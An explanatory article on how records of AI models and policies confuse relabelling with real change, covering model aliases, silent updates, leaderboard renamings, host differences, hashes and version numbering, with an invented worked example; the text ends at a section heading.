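# Telling real change from relabelling in long-run records of AI models and policies

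## What counts as a change in a record of AI systems

AI companies release new models every few weeks, alter models already in service, and revise the documents that describe and govern them. Researchers, regulators and customers who follow these changes over months or years rely on dated records of models, scores, documents and measurements. The people who keep these records make two kinds of error because they mistake labels for what they refer to. They log a new name, version number or reissued document as a change when the underlying model or policy stayed the same, and they miss changes to a model or policy that kept its old name.

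### Who keeps the records, and what an entry holds

Release trackers list models as developers publish them. One tracker, run by the research group Epoch AI, covers 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Records* describes its fields, which include the model's name, the organisation that built it, the publication date and, where Epoch AI could find them, details such as the number of parameters and the computing power used in training. Each name must be unique because the database uses it to tell entries apart. Staff enter the 15th when they know only the month of publication, and 1 July when they know only the year. A later correction can therefore move an entry by months even though the model hasn't changed. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, not every version gets an entry. If a family has several sizes or training checkpoints, staff prefer the one that used the most computing power, and less prominent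 models may wait months to be added.

Leaderboards rank models by a test. On Arena, visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and each entry is a model's name and score. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear. Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes predate the model's public release, and it removes a model that it ranked early if the released version differs. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena differed from the publicly downloadable one because Meta had customised it to please human judges. Arena then added the public version separately, according to its statement reproduced in Willison (2025).

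Policy monitors store copies of company documents and compare them. An entry in ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) has a detection date, a severity rating, a summary, a count of modified passages and a hash, a short string computed from the document's contents that changes if any character does. Other monitors depend more on human reading. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, follows company safety policies on a dashboard it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies in successive dated versions.

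API probes measure the models themselves by sending requests through the channel that outside software uses (the API). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model. They requested a one-token reply (a token is a word or part of one) and stored the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues a model refused to write about.

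Providers also keep their own logs. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. The notes covered launches and prices far better than changes in the behaviour of models already on sale.

### Layers that change separately

Every entry ties a name to something else, and that something has parts that move independently.

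The core of an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns a request into a reply. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier meant never to point to anything else. An alias is a name that the provider may point to different snapshots over time. Re-pointing means making an existing identifier lead to a different model. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, while `chat-latest` leads to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, so it is re-pointed regularly. Abraham and Bucknall document similar names at Google and DeepSeek.

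The format of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that dateless names track the latest version.

One model can also carry two names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that runs more computation in parallel for each answer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A tracker would record each pair as two models if it counted names, but as one if it counted underlying models.

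Users interact with a served system, which includes the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's request), filters, routing between models, numerical precision and tools. Any of the others can change while the weights stay fixed. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights were unchanged. On 13 March, it fixed a bug in the component that reads images for GPT-5.4 and kept the model's name, although the fix could improve some answers. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May without renaming it.

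A change in numerical precision could count as a change to the model or to the service. Companies that host other developers' models often store the weights in a coarser number format to save memory, a step known as quantization. Abraham and Bucknall class this as a change to the model, but the developer's published weights stay the same, and two hosts can run them at different precisions. Together AI disclosed the format in which it served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq served the same model without disclosing the precision.

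The documents about a served system are separate from the system itself. The main one is the system card, often called a model card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Cards and models do not always match one to one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026. Company policies are another set of documents, and they usually apply to the whole service, whichever model is running.

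The last layer is the test. On 12 October 2026, Arena renamed one of its scores and changed what it measured, from how quickly a model recovered from a failed computer command to how rarely its commands failed. Many models shifted position, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, and the cause was the new formula.

### False changes and missed changes

Whether the label changed and whether the thing changed are separate questions, which gives four kinds of event.

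| | The thing changed | The thing stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The label changed** | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a new model with a new name (April 2026) | Arena renamed trinity-large to trinity-large-preview (April 2026) |
| **The label stayed the same** | OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its old name (May 2026) | Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` (June to December 2025) |

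A reader who relies on labels is right in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The top-right cell is relabelling, where the name, version number or packaging changes but the thing named stays the same. Logging it as a new model creates a false change, which is an entry that records a change when only the label, format or measurement changed. The bottom-left cell produces a missed change, which is a real change that the record does not show, usually because the label stayed the same. OpenAI announced its update of GPT-5.5 Instant, so only a record based solely on names would miss it. If the provider discloses nothing, it is a silent change, and even a careful reader of announcements will miss it.

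A record can contain many updates that don't change a document's substance. Between 9 July and 20 August 2026, ConductAtlas logged eleven updates to the GPT-5.5 system card. Ten came from a rotating list of links to other OpenAI articles, and one of those also included a rearranged header. The eleventh came from the formatting of the title. OpenAI's last dated revision of the card was on 24 April. ConductAtlas described all eleven updates accurately and rated them low severity, so they are misleading only if someone uses their number to measure how much the card changed.

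Missed changes are harder to count because nobody recorded them. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at their 189 endpoints in a little over four months. No provider confirmed any of them, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new serving software. Still, 34 of the 37 affected models with openly published weights, where customers have the most reason to expect a name to refer to one fixed model.

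A single renaming can create a false change and hide a real one. On 2 March 2026, Arena renamed an older image model on one of its leaderboards from grok-imagine-image to grok-imagine-image (20260207) and gave the original name to a newer version. Anyone matching entries by name would mistake the older model for a new one and miss that the original name now referred to a different model.

### Four standards of sameness

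All of this assumes that someone can say whether the thing changed, and that depends on the standard.

The strictest standard of sameness for stored objects is that every bit of the weights or document matches. Comparing hashes can establish this, but only for the files hashed. If the weights match but the system prompt does not, users may get different answers.

A second standard compares the probabilities of the systems' replies. Comparing single replies proves little, because language models usually pick each token partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the first system gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the second system does. The two systems are the same if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt and every reply. Chauvin and colleagues adopt this definition and apply it to serving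 hardware and software as well, because, they argue, any systematic difference can spoil a repeated experiment.

Equivalent performance on a task is a looser standard. Suppose one model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly and another answers questions 21 to 100 correctly. Both score 80%, but on 40 questions only one of them is right. A buyer who needs 80% accuracy can use either model, but a researcher who wants to reproduce particular answers can't substitute one for the other.

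A policy is best treated as unchanged if it makes the same commitment in different words. On 24 May 2026, OpenAI removed three sentences from its Safety Standards page and modified three more. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) rates the revision low in severity and neutral in direction. The wording changed, but whether the commitment changed is a matter of judgment. The deleted sentences concerned safety testing and real-world feedback, and a reader who took them as promises could dispute the rating.

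A change is material only if it matters by a standard stated beforehand, such as whom a rule binds or how often a model refuses. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current governance frameworks use "material" and "substantial" to trigger duties to disclose or re-test, but rarely set a behavioural threshold for either word.

The return of Claude Fable 5 counts as a change under one standard but not under another. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on 1 July under the same name. In between, the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, receives it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

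Judged by its weights, Fable 5 did not change, given Anthropic's general rule that it does not update the weights behind an existing identifier. The output distribution of the served system did change, because another model now answered some prompts that Fable 5 would have answered in June. Performance on a given task may or may not have changed, depending on how often the task triggers the classifier. Arena later restricted Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward. It gave no reason in its log, but the model returned that day.

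### Ten events in an invented log

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes a model called Heron, and a tracker follows both for a year by reading names, version numbers, titles and dates. A change counts as real if it alters the distribution of answers that users receive under any Heron name, or what Larkfield has committed to.

| | Month | Event | New label? | Real change? | Result of counting labels |
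|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | Larkfield replaces Heron 1 with the newly trained Heron 2 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 2 | February | A leaderboard renames Heron 2 "Heron 2 Preview" | Yes | No | False change |
| 3 | March | Larkfield reissues the Heron 2 system card with a new date and the same text | Yes | No | False change |
| 4 | April | Larkfield rewrites Heron 2's system prompt | No | Yes | Missed change |
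| 5 | May | Larkfield merges two policies under a new title and keeps every commitment | Yes | No | False change |
| 6 | July | Larkfield releases Heron 3 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 7 | August | Larkfield re-points `heron-latest` from Heron 2 to Heron 3 | No | Yes | Missed change |
| 8 | September | Larkfield adds a classifier that blocks some coding requests | No | Yes | Missed change |
| 9 | October | The leaderboard renames and redefines a score, and Heron 3 rises | Yes | No | False change |
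| 10 | November | Larkfield narrows a safety rule from all models to its largest, under the same title and date | No | Yes | Missed change |

The tracker logs six changes, and six real changes took place, but the totals match only by coincidence, since just two events are on both lists. If C is the number of real changes that the tracker records, F the number of false changes and M the number of missed ones, the label count is C + F and the true count is C + M. The two counts differ by F − M, so they match whenever F and M are equal, and here both are four.

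The problem appears when the year is split in half. From January to June the tracker logs four changes when only two occurred, and from July to December it logs two when four occurred. Someone reading the labels would conclude that the pace of change had halved, when it had doubled.

The true count also depends on the standard used. If only new weights count as a change, only the January and July releases qualify, and the six labels overstate the total threefold. But a customer whose software calls `heron-latest` would have started getting Heron 3 only in August, with no change in the name.

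## How model names come to point at different models

When a customer calls `heron-latest`, the provider looks up which snapshot the name points to at that moment, either directly or through an alias. A router then sends the request to a machine that holds a copy of the model, and filters may inspect both the request and the reply. If another company hosts the model, that company runs these steps itself, with its own names and settings.

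A model name can also point to another name. Google (2026) records in its Gemini changelog that `gemini-pro-latest` switched to `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 21 January 2026. On 9 March, Google shut down the model behind `gemini-3-pro-preview` and pointed that name at `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Google lists no change to `gemini-pro-latest` between those dates, so its users probably got a new model because Google repointed a different name.

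API responses often include a field that identifies the model behind them, such as `modelVersion` in Gemini's API. Logging this field takes very little effort and catches any re-pointing that the provider reports there. But the provider supplies the value, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders verify it. Only two of the nine providers they studied publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases point to, and a list of current targets doesn't show earlier ones. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when `gpt-4o` had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot, and one reply gave a table of targets with no dates.

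### The naming rules of four providers

| Provider | Names that stay on one model | Names that move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model ID, with or without a date | Short aliases for models before Claude 4.6 |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Short names, such as `gpt-5`, and `chat-latest` |
| Google | Versioned names, until Google retires the model and redirects the name | Names ending in `-latest` |
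| DeepSeek | None in its changelog | All its main names, including `deepseek-v4-flash` |

Anthropic has the strictest rule. It fixes both the weights and the configuration behind a model ID, and it gives an updated version a new ID. Its dateless IDs still cause confusion. Abraham and Bucknall call `claude-sonnet-4-6` an alias in one passage but describe that generation's IDs as immutable in another. Anthropic may also change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities) under the same ID. It tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable ID starts to behave differently.

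OpenAI pairs short names with dated snapshots. Its *Deprecations* page lists dozens of retiring models, often with both names, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. In a July 2025 copy of its API reference, OpenAI advises customers to use the dated, pinned version, because the same prompt may work differently on the next snapshot.

The name `chat-latest` is meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026, repointed it on 28 May and 24 June, and lists further changes on 6 August and 7 October. Until June it pointed to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, but since August it has pointed to the latest model available to paying subscribers. Measurements taken through `chat-latest` over the year may therefore mix two product lines as well as several versions.

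On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed another image bug, which had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both model names and recommended that customers rerun any evaluations that use images. The models had been released three days earlier, and image tests run before the fix measured them with a fault they no longer have.

Google has redirected names that it had called stable. It released `gemini-3.7-flash` for general use on 13 August 2026, then retired it on 8 October and began routing its requests to `gemini-3.8-flash`. The same day, it redirected `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. But Google shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` in June without a redirect, so you can't tell from a name's form whether requests for a retired model will return an error or go to another model.

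The official logs can also be edited after publication. OpenAI's notice dated 11 June 2026 recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as the replacement for a retiring GPT-5 snapshot, but OpenAI didn't release that model until 9 July. A customer's copy of the table, posted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*, lists `gpt-5.5` in the same cell. OpenAI must have updated the recommendation without changing the date. In OpenAI's August copy of its changelog, the entry for 7 August names a model `daybreak-blue-latest`, while the same entry in OpenAI's November copy names it `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest`. Anyone who uses these logs to date changes needs to keep old copies of them.

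### Ten models called deepseek-chat

Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the dates and, for some releases, the gains the company measured.

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Change reported in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Following instructions: 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH): 55.0% to 71.0% |
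| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with DeepSeek's coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | No scores |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME): 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
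| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No scores |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No scores |

The first entry is an upgrade, so the name was in use before the list begins. The gaps between entries range from one week to five months, and the changes differ in size. DeepSeek said that V3.1-Terminus kept its predecessor's capabilities, while V3-0324 gained almost 20 points on AIME. A researcher who tested `deepseek-chat` in February 2025 and again in April would have found a large jump in mathematics under the same model name. DeepSeek announced each of these changes.

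DeepSeek's reasoning model had its own name, `deepseek-reasoner`, separate from `deepseek-chat`. From August 2025 both names pointed to V3.1, `deepseek-chat` with thinking switched off and `deepseek-reasoner` with it on, so a tracker that counted names would have counted one model as two. DeepSeek's log also contains mistakes. Its entry for 20 January 2025 introduces `deepseek-reasoner` as DeepSeek-R1, then gives that name as the one to use for calling DeepSeek-V3.

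In April 2026 DeepSeek moved `deepseek-chat` again, to V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. The replacement name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, pointed to three models in under five months, even though its version number made it look more like the name of a fixed model. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a version that had the same size and architecture but had repeated the last stage of training. On 10 September it retired that version and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. On 17 October DeepSeek updated the model under the current name, `deepseek-flash`, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3.

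### The redirected Gemini previews

In 2025 Google redirected a model name that contained a date. On 4 April it released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, the paid counterpart of a free experimental model from 25 March. On 6 May it released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and pointed the March name at the new model. On 26 June it pointed both names at the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`, and in November it announced that both would shut down on 2 December. By the dates in Google's changelog, the March name was in service for 242 days and pointed to the March model for the first 32.

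Google made the redirect public from the start. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the March name now led to the May model at the same price, and that they did not need to do anything. This notice came near the end of a post about coding, and Willison (2025) rushed out support for the new name in his own software before he read that far.

Some customers didn't know that Google had redirected the March preview's name to the May preview. One of them got an email about the end of the May preview and asked, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, what would happen to the March preview, which their software still called. Another user replied that the March preview had gone weeks earlier. The free experimental name added to the confusion because Google had not redirected it. A developer saw `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` in the `modelVersion` field and concluded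 that the whole redirect had failed. A reply in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) explained that Google had redirected only the paid name.

The angriest reaction is in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. Developers reported that their internal tests now failed, that replies took longer, and that the May model lost track of long documents. Most of these reports are impressions, and Google could point to the May model's first place on Arena's web-development leaderboard as evidence of improvement. Both sides could be right if the model got better at building web pages and worse at reading long texts. One participant cited a public test of recall from long fiction, on which the March model had scored 90% with 120,000 tokens of text. After the redirect, the model reached through the March preview's name scored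 about the same as the May model, while the one reached through the experimental name kept its higher score.

The same participant then checked whether the March model was still available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. They fixed the random seed, set the sampling randomness to zero, and compared the text, token probabilities and length of the replies. On Vertex AI, the March preview differed from the May preview and matched the March experimental model. That match makes ordinary randomness an unlikely explanation for the difference, although the participant posted no data. If the finding is right, one name led to two models on the same day, depending on which Google service received the request.

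The June redirect drew fewer complaints. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer wrote that the May preview had got worse and now resembled the stable version. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the preview's name to the stable version. The customer detected the switch from the answers alone, but forums attract people whose suspicions turn out to be right, and nobody knows how many users noticed nothing.

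### One model under several names

At the end of May 2025, users could request Google's newest Gemini 2.5 Pro by its own name or by the name of its March predecessor, and Google's publicity called it the "I/O edition". Promotion to a stable release also adds names. In June Google said that its latest preview would become the stable version within a couple of weeks, and it released `gemini-2.5-pro` on 17 June. If Google did as it had said, a tracker that listed both the preview and the stable release counted one model twice. DeepSeek instead kept an old name for a model with new training when it promoted V4-Flash in July 2026. Readers therefore can't tell from the words "stable" and "official" in a release note whether the model changed.

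A model's nickname can become part of its identifier. Google's image model `gemini-3.1-flash-image` was also called Nano Banana 2, and `gemini-3-pro-image` was called Nano Banana Pro. In October 2026 Google released the successor to Nano Banana 2 as `gemini-nano-banana-2.1`. Software that looked for the next version number after `gemini-3.1-flash-image` would not have found it.

A product tier can also change from a separate model name to a setting. GPT-5.5 Pro had its own identifier in April 2026, but OpenAI tells users of the retiring `gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06` to move to `gpt-5.6-sol` and set its reasoning mode to `pro`. Someone counting identifiers would conclude that OpenAI had dropped the tier. Conversely, Daybreak Blue has its own model name but is an access programme for security work, which OpenAI launched in August. It gives approved customers access to general-purpose models such as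 GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaderboards also rename entries, as Arena did with trinity-large.

The same model can have different names on different cloud platforms, so matching names exactly would fill a record with false changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's own API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, Anthropic's format adds the prefix `anthropic.` and the suffix `-v1:0`. AWS's *Available models* lists names without the prefix for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate Amazon product. Anthropic dropped the Bedrock suffix between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some newer models take another prefix, such as `us.` or `global.`, for the region that handles the request.

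### One name at different hosts

Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* stated in 2025 that model snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The rest of the served system can still differ between hosts, and so can the date when each host retires the model.

Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The developer Cohere withdrew `command-r-03-2024` in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until the following August. A record that marks these models as "retired" without naming the host is therefore wrong about Bedrock for those months.

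Hosts also filter content differently. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a GPT-5 model may refuse a prompt on Azure and answer it on OpenAI's API. Researchers who switched from one to the other midway through a study of refusals could mistake Microsoft's filter for a change in the model. Numerical precision is harder to compare because only one of seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed it. Hosts can also redirect names. Groq, for example, sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

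The broadest measurements of such differences come from Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, who studied Chinese open-weight models, mainly DeepSeek's and Qwen's, on up to 29 hosts. They collected the data between October and December 2025 through AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts. They argue that the unit to measure is the service, which they define as

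S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t),

where v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol (the format of requests and replies), W the amount of text the service accepts at once, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Two services with the same v can differ in everything else.

Price varied least, with most hosts charging within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models. Speed varied much more. On about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave an average output speed about 90% higher than DeepSeek's own service. Some hosts accepted less text than others, which makes long-document tests impossible on those hosts however good the model is. Speed also changed over time at the same host, and for several models replies began sooner at the end of the quarter than in the first week after listing.

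Protocols and errors matter most to anyone who runs automated probes. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, 12.2 of them offered a given model in OpenAI's request format and 3.6 in Anthropic's. When a request failed, some hosts reported success and returned an empty reply. A monitor that counts empty replies as refusals would record a server failure as a change in the model's behaviour.

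The study did not test whether hosts ran identical weights or gave equally good answers, and Li and colleagues warn that a shared name doesn't prove either. Neither the threshold for a "slow" response nor the request logs are public. Several authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. The differences in protocol and accepted text length are the easiest findings for others to check, and they are enough to show that a record needs the host and date beside the model's name.

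### Why providers redirect names, and why users object

DeepSeek says it keeps old names for compatibility, so that programs using them continue to run. It kept both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` when it merged the models behind them in 2024, and it routed the retired V4 Flash names to V4.1 Flash in September 2026. Kilpatrick's reason is that the May 2025 version of Gemini made fewer errors when calling outside tools, and the redirect gave everyone that improvement at once. Limited capacity adds pressure, since every old model in service needs hardware. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, to keep enough capacity for existing and new applications.

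The developers who objected had usually tested their prompts against one particular model. One developer had spent a long time on legal text comparison with the March version of Gemini and reported that the work was now broken. Traffic data suggest that many customers prefer to keep using the same version. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B remained in use after later Qwen releases. They suggest that customers keep a version that has passed their own tests, though their data can't confirm the reason.

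*Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* complained chiefly about the date in the March model's name. Developers had taken the date as a promise of a fixed model, and they asked Google for a written policy on dated names. Google could reply that the model was only a preview. OpenAI warns that it may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice, and a working substitute disrupts a running application less than an error does. But this defence doesn't address the complaint about the date, nor does it apply to `gemini-3.7-flash`, which Google had released for general use.

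The two sides disagree about how an application ought to fail. A shutdown breaks it visibly and forces its owner to choose a replacement, while a redirect keeps it running but may change its answers without the owner noticing. A redirect is probably better for a shopping assistant, but a shutdown is better for a long-run record because it gives each affected series a known end. OpenAI's withdrawal of `gpt-4-0613`, set for 23 October 2026, does this for every series built on that snapshot. A series built on `gemini-3.7-flash` continues after 8 October with another model's answers in it.

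## Identifying a model by its contents instead of its name

The name `deepseek-chat` stayed the same through all ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted. Software developers faced a similar problem long before AI companies did, because two servers can offer different programs under the same name and version. They solved it by computing an identifier from the file itself. This works for any model whose files outsiders can download, such as those on Hugging Face, but not for closed models available only through an API.

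### Hashes, tags and digests

The usual tool is a hash, like those ConductAtlas stores for policy documents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes establish that two files are identical. If the hashes differ, so do the files, but the difference could be anything from one bit to every bit.

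A software container packages a program with everything it needs to run. You can request one by its tag, such as `heron-server:2.1`, or by its digest, a hash of its contents. The publisher can move a tag to a new package at any time, even if the tag looks like a version number, but a digest always refers to the same package because different contents would produce a different hash. Tags resemble model aliases and digests resemble snapshot names, except that anyone who downloads a container can recompute its digest, while customers of a closed model have to trust the provider's snapshot name.

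Other identifiers help separate records refer to the same software. A package URL puts the registry, name and version on one line, as in `pkg:pypi/requests@2.31.0` for a library in Python's public registry. It identifies the registry the name comes from, but the registry still has to keep the same contents under that version. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, uses identifiers that contain a hash. Renaming a file doesn't change the identifier for its contents, but it does change the identifier for its folder, which also covers the names of the files inside.

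A hash alone can't show that a program came from a particular piece of source code. Compiling the same code twice often gives two different files, because many tools insert the time or a folder's location. In a reproducible build, developers remove these differences so that anyone with the same code and tools gets an identical file. Retraining a large model this way is rarely practical, but the idea works for the steps after training. Someone who suspects that a new file is a converted copy of an old model can repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings, then compare the hashes.

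### How Git recognises a renamed file

Git, the version-control program behind GitHub and Hugging Face, doesn't record renames. It looks for them when a user compares two versions of a project. If one file has disappeared and another with the same hash has appeared, Git reports a rename. If no hashes match, it estimates how much of the old file survives in the new one and divides that by the size of the larger file. By default, it reports a rename if the result is at least 50%.

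Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, replaces a 10,000-byte policy file with a differently named file of 12,000 bytes, and 9,000 bytes of the old text survive. The similarity is 9,000 / 12,000 = 75%, so Git reports a rename with edits. If Larkfield had also merged in another policy, bringing the new file to 22,000 bytes, the similarity would be 41%. Git would then report one deleted file and one new file, even though 90% of the old policy was still in force. The score also ignores meaning, so deleting "not" from a rule would barely lower it.

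Git's similarity score doesn't help with most weight files. They are so large that repositories usually store them elsewhere and keep only a short pointer with the file's hash and size in Git. Git compares these pointers, so the score can't distinguish a lightly retrained model from an unrelated one.

### Version numbers and what changed

Semantic versioning is a convention for numbering versions to show what kind of change each update makes. In version 2.4.1, the 2 is the major number, which developers raise when an update may break programs that relied on the previous version. They raise the minor number, here 4, for new features that break nothing, and the last number, here 1, for fixes.

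The convention works only if people agree on what "break" means. An update to a software library breaks a program if the program no longer runs correctly. A new model can accept the same requests and return replies in the same format, but stop one customer's prompts from working while improving the results of another's. Developers reported this kind of damage in May 2025, when Google redirected requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model.

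Hugging Face doesn't enforce a versioning scheme, so developers put version numbers in model names as they like. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied these naming practices in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. They collected 196,211 language models in March 2024 and kept the 52,227 that had at least a million parameters and a base model they could identify. Only 3,471 of the names, or 6.6%, contained a version such as v2 or v1.3. In a sample of 384 names, they found 148 ways of combining elements such as the base model, size and task.

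They then tested whether the version numbers reflected what had changed. They sampled 330 models with major versions, such as v2, and 288 with minor versions, such as v1.3, and looked for an earlier or later version of each by the same owner. They found none for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. The remaining pairs differed as follows.

| What changed between the two versions | Major versions | Minor versions |
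|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weight file | 67% | 48% |
| Size of the README file | 68% | 75% |
| Text of the model card | 71% | 80% |

Ajibode and colleagues also sorted the changes that developers described into nine categories and found no significant difference between major and minor versions. They suggested that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Their file comparison suggests that the numbers are not entirely arbitrary, because major versions changed the base model and the weight file significantly more often. Even so, about half of the minor versions also changed the weights.

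The true share may be higher, because the study compared the sizes of weight files and not their hashes. Retraining a model changes its weights but usually not their number, so the file can stay the same size. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) compared 173 releases of 27 models and found that successive releases mostly changed the values of the weights and kept the architecture and the number of parameters. Comparing hashes would catch all of these changes, including the many that comparing sizes would miss. File size can also change when the weights have not, since saving the same weights in another format may make the file larger or smaller.

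### From repositories to models in service

On Hugging Face, developers save changes to a model's repository in batches called commits. Each commit has a revision hash, computed from every file in the repository and the commit's message, author, date and predecessor. Anyone who downloads a model by its revision hash gets the same files each time, while the default name, `main`, gives the latest files. Developers can attach a fixed version tag to a revision, but Castaño and colleagues found tags in only about 550 of some 380,000 repositories.

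A revision hash alone is a poor way to identify a model because it changes even when someone corrects a typo in the README. In more than 2.5 million commits up to November 2023, Castaño and colleagues counted 224,789 edits to README files and 137,669 to files named `pytorch_model.bin`, a common name for the weights. A tracker that logged a new model at every revision would record many false changes. It can avoid them by also storing the hash of each weight file.

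A signed manifest is a list of a model's files and their hashes, which the developer signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the developer and that the files still match it. The signature doesn't show that the model is new, since a developer can sign a renamed copy of an old one.

A bill of materials for AI lists a model's components, such as its base model, training data and software. It can expose relabelling if two differently named models list the same base model, with the same hash, and no further training. But developers have to fill it in, and many document very little. Ajibode and colleagues found that 33% of the models they studied had no model card. For 71%, nothing in the name, tags or configuration file showed whether the developer had fine-tuned the base model (trained it further), quantised it or altered it another way.

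These methods identify files that people download. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, also identifies each model deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. No other provider or host in their study offers anything equivalent.

Suppose Larkfield publishes the weights of a small model, Heron Mini, and Replicate hosts it. In March a researcher measures how often Heron Mini refuses a set of requests, gets 12%, and records the deployment's hash. In September the same test gives 20%, and the hash is different. The researcher can send the requests to the March version again. If it still refuses 12%, the new deployment explains the rise. If it also refuses 20%, something in the test must have changed, perhaps the way the researcher counts refusals. If the host had replaced the model under the same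 name and withdrawn the old version, the researcher couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Recording the hash is a much stronger check than recording a name alone, because Replicate would have to break its own rule to serve something other than the version tested. Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate this when they write that the hash lets an evaluator verify later that the model in service is bit-identical to the one tested. The evaluator receives replies and can't hash the files on Replicate's machines, so the check depends on Replicate running the version that the hash identifies.

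### Why the same model can have different hashes

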